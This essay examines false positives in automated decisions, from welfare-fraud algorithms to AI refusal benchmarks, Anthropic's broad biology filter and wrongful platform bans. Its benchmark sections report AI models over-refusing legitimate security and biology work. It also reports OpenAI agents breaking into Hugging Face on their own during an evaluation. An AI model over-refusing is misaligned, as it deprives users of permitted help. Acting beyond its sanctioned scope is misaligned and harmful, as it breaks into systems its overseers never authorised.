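Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents Amsterdam as a failure because the city followed all the advice on responsible AI and still ended up with a biased model that was no more effective than its staff. De Zwart thinks the city used every recommended tool on a fundamentally bad idea.

The trial can also be read as a success, because Amsterdam's officials responded to bad results better than those in Rotterdam or at DWP. The city tested a plausible model on 1,600 applicants, found that it didn't work and switched it off, at an estimated cost of about €535,000. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it suspended that model only after journalists had investigated. DWP kept going despite three years of results at little more than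 half the level of its pilot.

This second reading is mostly right about the model but less convincing about the city's decision as a whole, because stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision to stop "a bit like no decision". A month before the pilot ended, the city's executive had agreed with its auditors in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Municipality of Amsterdam, 2023) that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has since postponed it several times.

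Some people objected to the idea itself, so no result could have satisfied them. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to abandon the experiment in March 2022. It wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate. It had already persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too and said the council had always told the city so.

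### Effects that a short trial misses

An inquiry into Jharkhand's ration shops would have heard from families who went hungry, and could have documented the harm in more detail than a survey. But it would have struggled to discover that the fingerprint check wasn't reducing leakage, because that takes a comparison with shops that had no machines. Without that comparison, the state could have cited any honest-looking record as evidence of success. The trial also counted households for whom little changed, and inquiries seldom hear from them.

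But a trial tests only the use its organisers planned. The lottery in Jharkhand measured the effect of asking for a fingerprint. The larger losses came when officials used the resulting records to cut deliveries, and by then no group of shops was left untouched for comparison. An organisation that approves a check because a trial found no harm may later attach harsher consequences to it, and the trial will not have measured their effects.

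Short trials also miss people who give up slowly. A woman whose fingerprint fails may come back three times, then send her son, and stop trying only after a year. In Amsterdam, someone who heard about the algorithm and decided not to apply would not have been among the 1,600 applications, so both the false positive rate and the city's own measure would have left that person out.

Britain's housing benefit reviews have run for six years, long enough for such effects to build up. According to Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, DWP has asked the council to review only claimants of pension age in 2026–27, and the council suspends any claim whose review is not complete within a month. Since 2020, DWP has compared councils by the reductions they make to people's benefit, as DWP's *Housing Benefit operational information performance support and engagement* (2025)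 explains. Councils get no credit on that measure for finding that they have underpaid a pensioner, or for learning why a pensioner did not return the form.

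## Benchmarks: AI models that refuse security defenders and biologists

A trial of a benefit check takes months and may leave somebody without a meal. Testing an AI model is quicker, because researchers can send it thousands of requests and count how many it declines. They call a fixed set of test requests a benchmark. Several recent benchmarks concern people whose harmless work resembles harmful work, such as engineers who defend computer networks and biologists who study toxins and viruses. When a model or its filter shuts out a legitimate user by declining a harmless request, researchers call it *over-refusal*.

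### Two layers that can stop a request

Two layers can stop a request to a commercial AI model. One is the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests. It may reason about a request before declining, and it writes its own refusal. The other is a filter that the provider runs alongside the model to screen requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. If the filter flags either one, the user may get a standard notice or an answer from a different model.

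A provider can change its filter quickly, but changing a trained refusal usually means retraining the model. People who run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computers face only the trained refusals, unless they add a filter themselves.

Filters now cause most refusals, at least in computer security. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, recorded 5,614 refusals across seven commercial models. Filters or automatic switches to another model caused 5,586 of them. So when a security engineer complains that a model misjudged her request, a filter probably blocked it, and the model itself may have answered it.

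Automated filters shut out harmless people well before chatbots were common. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of them, but only 14 percent without the standing instructions Meta supplied. Newer models soon answered nearly all of these questions, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated 80,000 harder ones. Among 32 models, those that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Newer models usually over-refused less than their predecessors, but language can still affect refusals.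 *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that refused to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive words. It suggests that in Spanish and Chinese, idioms and informal style explain these refusals better than complicated sentences do.

### Students defending a network

XSTest and OR-Bench used invented questions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a legitimate defender, but the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent.

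The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained a word associated with attacks, such as "exploit", and 11.2 percent of the others. Defenders can hardly avoid such words because they have to discuss the attacks they want to stop.

The models seem to have refused requests that resembled an attacker's as a whole. They were probably not using a simple list of forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given only whether a request contained attack words or a statement of authorisation, the classifier ranked a refused request above an answered one 57 percent of the time, barely better than chance. It did so 83 percent of the time when given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning.

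The refusal rate was highest for some of the most useful defensive work. It was 43.8 percent for system hardening (closing weaknesses in a computer's settings) and 34.3 percent for analysing malicious software. But the paper doesn't give the number of requests behind these figures. The 43.8 percent could be 7 refusals out of 16, and the true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 67 percent. Judging from the other percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word.

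Campbell and colleagues' method of counting refusals may also have inflated some rates. Their software looked for phrases typical of refusals, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malicious software might well contain. When people checked 200 responses, they counted 35 percent as refusals, while the software had counted 50 percent. These mistakes may be most common in the tasks that seem to have the highest refusal rates.

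Students who mentioned that they were authorised, or that they were taking part in the competition, were refused 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for everyone else. This is a correlation, like most of the study's comparisons, and students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous.

To test this, Campbell and colleagues had the same requests reworded without the statement, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. This is better evidence that the statement itself caused refusals, but the drop is only about ten refusals among roughly 130 requests, and the rewording sometimes changed other details too. The most striking figure, a 50 percent refusal rate for requests with both an attack word and a statement of authorisation, appears to come from 5 refusals in 10 requests.

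### Current models and security work

Saebo and colleagues tested ten much newer models on 430 known software weaknesses. For each weakness, they made three separate requests: to find and explain the flaw, to write a small demonstration that it is real, and to write a working attack. Security experts rated how far each demonstration would take an attacker. The researchers counted all 430 explanations and the 157 less dangerous demonstrations as safe, and everything else as risky.

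Five of the seven commercial models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. All five refused every request for a demonstration, however harmless. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered all but 5 of the 430 requests for an explanation, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of them. Such explanations are a routine part of checking one's own software.

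Whether GPT-6 Astra is too strict depends on where one puts the threshold. A company that considers any demonstration too dangerous to give to strangers would find only those five mistakes. Saebo and colleagues compared the experts' ratings in pairs and found that the two experts put the same demonstration on opposite sides of the threshold about 18 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, refused 93 percent of the less dangerous demonstrations but only 76 percent of the more dangerous ones. A safety margin can justify refusing harmless requests, but setting the threshold differently can't justify refusing them more often than harmful ones.

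The three open-weight models refused only 15 of 3,870 requests and completed about 60 percent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. Attackers can download these models, which lowers q, the share of harm that the commercial filters prevent. Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The same imbalance appeared in a real emergency in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, but the providers' filters blocked them, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Saebo and colleagues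 report that the intruders were OpenAI agents acting on their own during a security evaluation.

Hugging Face had the computers and skill to run another model, but a small hospital under attack might not. The company said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a model of their own ready before an attack.

### Biology tasks with a concealed hazard

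The wording of a biology request may give no sign of danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. The hazardous tasks read like ordinary laboratory work, and the danger becomes clear only after someone analyses the attached data, such as a genetic sequence or a protein structure.

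Wintermute and colleagues ran ten models as agents, in 16 combinations of model and supporting software. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

This result partly reflects the benchmark's design. The routine tasks contain many words that might trigger a filter, such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided obvious ones. The benchmark is therefore a deliberately hard test for any system that judges a task by its wording, and it can't show how much everyday biology the filters block.

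The combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the systems were reacting to wording. If stricter systems were better at recognising danger, some of them should have refused many hazardous tasks but few routine ones. The 16 combinations are not independent evidence, though, because they came from only four companies and half of them used Anthropic's models.

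Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters. The filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40 percent of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4 percent. A filter that blocks a task at the start also prevents the model from examining the data, the only place the hazard is visible.

Wintermute and colleagues therefore asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok then correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 percent. The researchers think this suggests reasoning could improve screening, but they call the estimates preliminary because filters still blocked so many tasks. In one set-up, asking GPT-5.5 to look for danger also led the model itself to reject 20 percent of the routine tasks, which were drawn from published research.

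Wintermute and colleagues don't think an ideal model would accept all 61 routine tasks. Legitimate research can also help someone do harm, and a company may reasonably refuse to help strangers with work it would trust a known laboratory to do. They treat the refusal rate on these tasks as a measure of strictness, and think developers should set it according to who their users are, with different rates for a public chatbot and a platform for verified scientists. A filter also doesn't have to stop everything, because laboratories' safety rules and the screening of DNA orders provide some protection.

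Some of the researchers have their own complaints as users. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, co-author Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

### Three tiers of biological knowledge

If the right amount of refusal depends on the user, a benchmark has to specify which users should get which answers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) does this with 542 expert-written questions sorted into three tiers. Most of the team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

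| Tier | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues put the questions to 52 models as an ordinary user would, so the models should have refused the first two tiers. They refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of those questions. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions in the third tier. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 23.7 percent of them, mostly ones close to a dangerous topic.

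If dangerous questions are rare, precision will still be low, as it was at the larger reserve. Suppose a model as strict as Sonnet 4.6 receives 100,000 questions, of which 100 are dangerous and the rest have the same mix of topics as the benchmark's harmless tier. It would refuse about 96 dangerous questions and 23,700 harmless ones, or about 250 harmless questions for each dangerous one, so its precision would be 0.4 percent. Those harmless refusals would be easy to justify if each dangerous question had a real chance of leading to a pandemic, but very hard to justify if the answers were in any university library.

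SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode". GPT-5.5 refused almost none of BioTIER's harmless questions, but it refused 44 percent of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the benchmarks test different things. BioTIER uses single questions, while BioSecBench-Refusal uses longer tasks with attached data, and many of its routine tasks could also be used for harm.

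The benchmarks also define mistakes differently. If a virologist with a good reason asks BioTIER's second kind of question as an ordinary user, the benchmark counts a refusal as correct. In the invented example of the gate, false positives disappeared in the same way once the department counted gathering as a harm. BioTIER does state that such researchers should get an answer once someone has verified them. Its low over-refusal figures therefore describe a setting where verified researchers have a separate means of access, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically built one for biology.

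As in the earlier benchmarks, models that refused more of the dangerous questions also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, however, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 percent of the dangerous questions to 73.5 percent, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. Over the same period, its filter went from causing none of its refusals to nearly all of them. Filters can therefore become stricter without blocking many more harmless questions, at least when those questions are as clear as most of BioTIER's.

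Two other models became much more permissive in the same weeks. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2 to 68.0 percent. A benchmark result therefore describes a service on a particular date. A biologist who was refused in May might have got an answer in July from a model with the same name.

Some developers now report both kinds of mistake. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that Beam refused 64.6 percent of BioTIER's dangerous questions, ranking second among 13 models, with only a small loss on the harmless ones.

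BioTIER also shows that one company's filter may achieve little on its own. The most permissive of the 52 models gave a substantive answer to about 95 percent of the dangerous questions, though the researchers didn't check whether those answers were correct or useful. SecureBio estimates that the best commercial models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. If so, a strict filter on a new model may mainly delay a patient attacker, while still turning away biologists for as long as they use that model.

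### What a request reveals about the person

A company's security team and an intruder may use the same words to request a scan of the company's code for weaknesses. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, conclude that a single request can't reliably reveal its author's intention. The competition students were legitimate because they were at a competition, but the models had no way to detect that.

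Telling a model the user's profession can make it more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 harmless requests about subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a supreme court. These statements raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20 in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly refused anything.

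This is stronger evidence than the students' requests because the researchers changed only the opening statement. They also ran the models on their own computer, so the refusals came from the models' training, not a provider's filter. Two of the models refused more often after a lawyer's polite introduction than after an explicit instruction to ignore their restrictions. With paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, claiming to work for a supreme court raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 19 to 40 percent, but Gemma 4 refused almost none with or without the claim.

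Saebo and colleagues added four kinds of background to their security requests, such as that the user was a student or worked on a security team. Three of the five current commercial models tested changed little. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests when given background, so honest users who explained themselves got less help. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, which would have benefited a user who lied.

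Nobody has established why a claim of authority counts against the user. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely.

The second explanation could be statistically reasonable. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with security and 10 of them are attackers. About 5 percent of the students in the competition mentioned their authorisation, so assume 5 percent of honest people do the same and half of the attackers falsely claim to be authorised. Then about 50 honest people and 5 attackers make the claim. Attackers are 1 percent of all users but about 9 percent of those who say they are authorised, so the claim is a warning sign, even though ten of every eleven people who make it are honest.

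People can easily change what they say. If claiming authority made refusal less likely, attackers would do it more often. If it made refusal more likely, attackers who noticed would stop, and the penalty would fall on honest people who didn't know better. A claim that anyone can make so easily should therefore count for very little in either direction.

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, recommend judging a request by what answering it would accomplish and ignoring its stated purpose. They ask how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much damage the attack could do and how much expertise it would take without the answer. To account for the harm of a wrongful refusal, they also ask how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests.

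A model that followed this approach would no longer penalise a lawyer or a student for honestly saying who they are. It would still have to treat a defender and an attacker alike when they ask for the same thing, so it would refuse the most dangerous requests from both. Linder and colleagues also note that judging requests one at a time can miss a danger that emerges over a whole conversation.

To treat the two differently, a provider needs evidence that is hard to fake. Verified access, which gives wider permissions to people whose identity, role or institution someone has checked, is meant to provide that evidence. But Marshall and colleagues point out that checking who a person is doesn't establish what that person intends to do.

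## Records from deployed systems: blocked biology questions and wrongful bans

Benchmarks measure how an AI model treats questions that researchers have chosen, so they can't show how many real users it turns away or what those users lose. Companies have records of this but publish little from them. One of the fullest public accounts is about Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology.

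### Why Anthropic blocked a whole subject

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations and offered Fable 5 to everyone, with filters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and a few other areas. When a filter flags a request, a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic's earlier biology filters covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had greatly expanded them because it worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, a model of this class outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained it for the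 task. Researchers use such viruses to deliver gene therapies, but the same predictive skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

In the system card for Mythos 5, a safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model could not replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. But it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts.

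Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise filter. It estimated in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this would have delayed the release by "weeks or months" for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Anthropic knew that a broad filter would frustrate legitimate biologists, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. It chose this class exclusion and, unlike the agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS, announced it on the day it began.

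The launch announcement also said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The filters could stay below that average and still block a whole profession. If 30 of every 1,000 sessions concern biology and the filters interrupt all of them, along with 15 sessions on other subjects, the average is 4.5 percent, but the rate for biologists is 100 percent.

### How the filter sorts questions

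The filter is a classifier that is smaller than Fable 5. Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, describing what the classifier should allow and block. It then prepares examples based on these rules and trains the classifier on them.

Anthropic classifies biology questions as clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless or clearly harmless. Dual-use questions could serve a good or a bad purpose, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Scientists making a live vaccine, for instance, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The very likely harmless questions are the safety margin, and the filter blocked many of them at launch.

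Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. It introduced the new version on 6 August, eight weeks after the launch. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now help far more often with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. The classifier still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

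The 85 percent figure also shows roughly how imprecise the first filter was. Of every 100 biology requests it diverted, the new filter would divert about 15. Unless the new filter misses many harmful requests, Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 should answer at least 85 of those 100. The first filter's precision was therefore at most about 15 percent by the company's later standard.

The true figure is probably much lower, because Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier stops something outside the categories it is meant to stop, and those categories include dual-use research. If a virologist asks an honest question about a vaccine and Opus answers it, the company counts that as a correct block. Even if all 15 of the remaining requests came from honest researchers, Anthropic's false positive rate for biology would still be zero.

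A month later, Anthropic used the figure differently. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, says the filter fires 85 percent less often on harmless requests about "elementary biology and medical questions". The August figure covered all diverted biology requests. Both may be correct, but readers couldn't tell from the September wording alone how much a working biologist had gained.

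### A test by an outsider

Somebody outside Anthropic measured the first filter. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which names no author, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a well-known collection of exam questions. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and put them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the same way. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives these results for Fable 5:

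| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and another asked which of the senses depend on chemicals.

The total of 43 blocked questions, or 36 percent, means little by itself, because it depends on what share of the subjects the tester chose were in biology. The result for high-school biology is much stronger. The filter blocked all 15 questions, which would have been very unlikely if it blocked fewer than about 78 percent of such questions in general.

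The tester also emphasised that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject. The evidence for that difference is weak, because a split as uneven as 15 and 11 would turn up about one time in ten even if the filter treated the two subjects alike.

The test is also limited because the questions weren't a random sample, exam questions aren't what most users ask, and the tester measured the filter only once. But the main result agrees with what Anthropic said about the launch. The tester ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from a script, and each blocked question produced an error message about a likely breach of the usage policy instead of an answer from a weaker model. According to the system card, developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 also get a refusal unless they set up a fallback.

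A vaccine researcher in Nigeria has described a more serious loss. The country's government had called for a Lassa fever vaccine, and the researcher wanted help choosing which fragments of the virus to include. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would help with. The Chinese model DeepSeek helped, and the researcher now has a design ready for the laboratory. The researcher didn't say which version of Claude they used, so it may not have been Fable 5, and one person's experience can't show how many others gave up. But it does show how easily someone, including a person with bad intentions, can switch to another model.

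### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released the current version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November and kept what *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the filters as "intentionally broad". They still divert a large fraction of dual-use questions in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Opus 5 now answers the diverted questions. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional work in biology, but biologists can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

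The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A toxicologist who only wants help tidying a spreadsheet could therefore trigger them with its contents. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with Opus until she switches back, and if the original request is still in the conversation, the filter may divert her again.

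She may also have to pay for the blocked request. To discourage coordinated attacks on its filters, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point. It justifies the difference by saying that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. But that rate leaves out honest researchers with dual-use questions, who are the people most likely to be charged.

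When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would for now be limited to its Opus models. How much they lose depends on the gap between the models, which may be narrowing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its filters off, better than Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from two months earlier. This is a single task, and ordinary users get Opus with its own filters on. Still, as the weaker models catch up, the Fable filter withholds less capability from both biologists and attackers.

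### Whether the breadth was justified

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the launch filters by arguing that users would otherwise, in practice, have had Opus all the time, instead of only the 5 percent of the time when the model switched to it. Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before, so biologists could still do everything in June that they could do in May.

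This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic should have released the model without a biology filter. It is less persuasive about how broad the filter had to be, since the August version shows that a narrower one was possible. It also omits the disadvantage to biologists when researchers in other fields get a better tool and they don't.

Blocking school biology as a safety margin can't have protected much by itself, because Opus 4.8 answered every question in the outside test and an attacker could have asked it instead. The best argument for such a wide margin is that a filter that blocks a whole subject is quicker to build than one that has to distinguish vaccine research from weapons research, and probably harder to trick. Anthropic points out that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that disguise does little to get past a filter that blocks ordinary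 research too.

Anthropic could test this argument by running both versions of the filter on the same set of disguised dangerous requests and publishing how many each one missed. If the August version missed no more than the first, the first filter's extra breadth gained the company eight weeks but no added protection. If the August version missed many more, the extra breadth was catching dangerous requests, and the company may have narrowed the filter too far. In the August announcement, Anthropic gives no such figures and says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

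Three other facts would help: how much more an attacker could do with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8 or a model that anyone can download, how many researchers the filter diverted and what they did next, and whether Anthropic could have exempted school biology before the launch. A simple exemption might have taken much less than eight weeks.

Anthropic supports its case for the filter with an American intelligence assessment that several states probably run biological or chemical weapons programmes. But Anthropic concedes in its system card that a sophisticated, determined state would have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the filters, for example by stealing the model. The filter is therefore more useful against groups that can't do this, and the case for its breadth depends mainly on how dangerous Fable 5 would make them.

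### Accounts banned by mistake

A biologist whose question is diverted still gets an answer from a good model, but when a platform deletes someone's account, that person may lose a business, years of photographs and a way to contact customers.

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would make more use of AI to ban accounts and rule on appeals. It later dismissed thousands of employees, some of whom had done this work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 21 July on users who said they had lost their accounts unfairly. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and deception, rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have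 signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a human review appeals.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about. If so, those cases are evidence about the older tools and can't show that the new ones are worse.

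The two percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying counts. If the 13 percent refers to mistakes per decision, and the new tools make over 15 percent more decisions, Meta will wrongly ban more people than before. "Mistakes" might also include violations that the tools missed, in which case wrongful bans could have risen while total mistakes fell.

Meta's count of mistaken bans also depends on how it finds them. If it relies on successful appeals, and the appeals system makes the same errors as the system that issued the ban, the worst mistakes will never be counted. Meta could avoid this by having people review a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

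The petition is a poor measure too. People who broke the rules or never lost an account may sign it, and many who were wrongly banned will never hear of it.

Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reported in July that a bug on the messaging platform may have led to around 8,200 wrongful bans. Such counts are rare, and this one is useful because it doesn't depend on who complained. But it covers only one known fault and leaves out people the system wrongly banned while working as designed. A bug is also the easiest cause to deal with, because fixing it need not let more offenders through.

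Google admitted a mistake in November, after a developer named Noah posted a picture of his disabled account and millions of people saw it. An employee of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publicly promised to fix the problem, and Noah had his account back within a day. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part," blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said such false positives were rare. But if a company with two billion accounts wrongly suspended even one in 100,000 of them each year, it would shut out 20,000 people.

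Another developer, Ed Andersen, said Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended monetization of his YouTube channel. One false positive can do much more damage when a company links many services to the same account.

Sharma points out that Noah's quick rescue isn't typical either, because most people have only an appeal form. Hackers seized the Meta accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. Complaints that reach the public come mostly from people with an audience or a journalist's help, so they show that a mistake is possible but not how common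 it is or who suffers most from it.

Rodney's case also shows how a system can correctly detect a violation on an account and still ban someone who didn't commit it. The hackers may have posted banned material from her account, and in that case a better detector would have found it and banned her sooner.

None of these cases establishes that a system shut out a particular class of legitimate users. Discord's bug may have affected users at random, or everyone who used a particular feature. Google's system might repeatedly suspend people who travel often or share a phone, because their logins look like a hijacker's. To find out, an outsider would need the false positive rate for each group, and the companies haven't published those rates.

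### Removals that hit whole groups

The evidence of class exclusion is better for people whose legitimate posts look like the material that platforms ban. People may upload the same video of an execution to help convict the killers or to celebrate them. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and it removed large numbers of recordings of the war in Syria. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 social media posts that it had cited as evidence in its reports and found that 619 (11 percent) had disappeared.

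Users may have deleted some of those 619 posts themselves, so 11 percent isn't a false positive rate. But the figure probably understates the problem in one respect, because Human Rights Watch could check only posts that stayed online long enough for its researchers to find them, and automated systems now remove many videos before anyone sees them. Losing such videos can matter in court. The International Criminal Court relied partly on videos from social media when it issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli in 2017.

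Health educators have a similar problem with nudity filters. Instagram's rules reasonably allowed pictures of nipples for health awareness, but its software enforced a cruder rule and in 2020 removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because its photographs showed nipples. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, ruled against the removal in January 2021. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Intimacy Justice, a campaign group, all 60 participating women's health businesses said Facebook had rejected their advertisements. Businesses with a grievance were probably more likely to take part, so the survey can't show how common rejection is across the field.

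The clearest comparison between groups comes from a 2022 report by the consultancy BSR, which Meta commissioned to study its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. BSR found no intention to discriminate, but Palestinians lost posts and reach when they badly needed to communicate. This is stronger evidence than a collection of complaints because BSR had access to Meta's internal data.

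Some of the Arabic removals were due to one word, "shaheed". It often means "martyr", but it has several other meanings, and people also use it for victims of accidents and crimes. Meta treated it as praise when people used it for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The Oversight Board reported in 2024 that the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. The Board recommended removing such posts only when they broke another rule or contained a clearer sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta largely agreed that July.

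The effects on speakers of smaller languages are harder to study. Companies have fewer examples for training classifiers in these languages and fewer employees who can check the results, so both kinds of mistake are likely to be more common. European law now requires the largest platforms to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy in each official language of the EU member states, but not in other languages. A platform could wrongly remove half of all harmless posts in Tigrinya or Burmese without having to report it.

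## Simulated tests: AI agents that take protective action themselves

Meta's nudity detector and Anthropic's biology filter enforce rules that people set. An AI agent with an email account and administrator rights can also decide for itself that someone is doing harm and choose how to respond. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulations, where the company, its staff and the wrongdoing are invented.

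### Claude Opus 4 and the falsified drug trial

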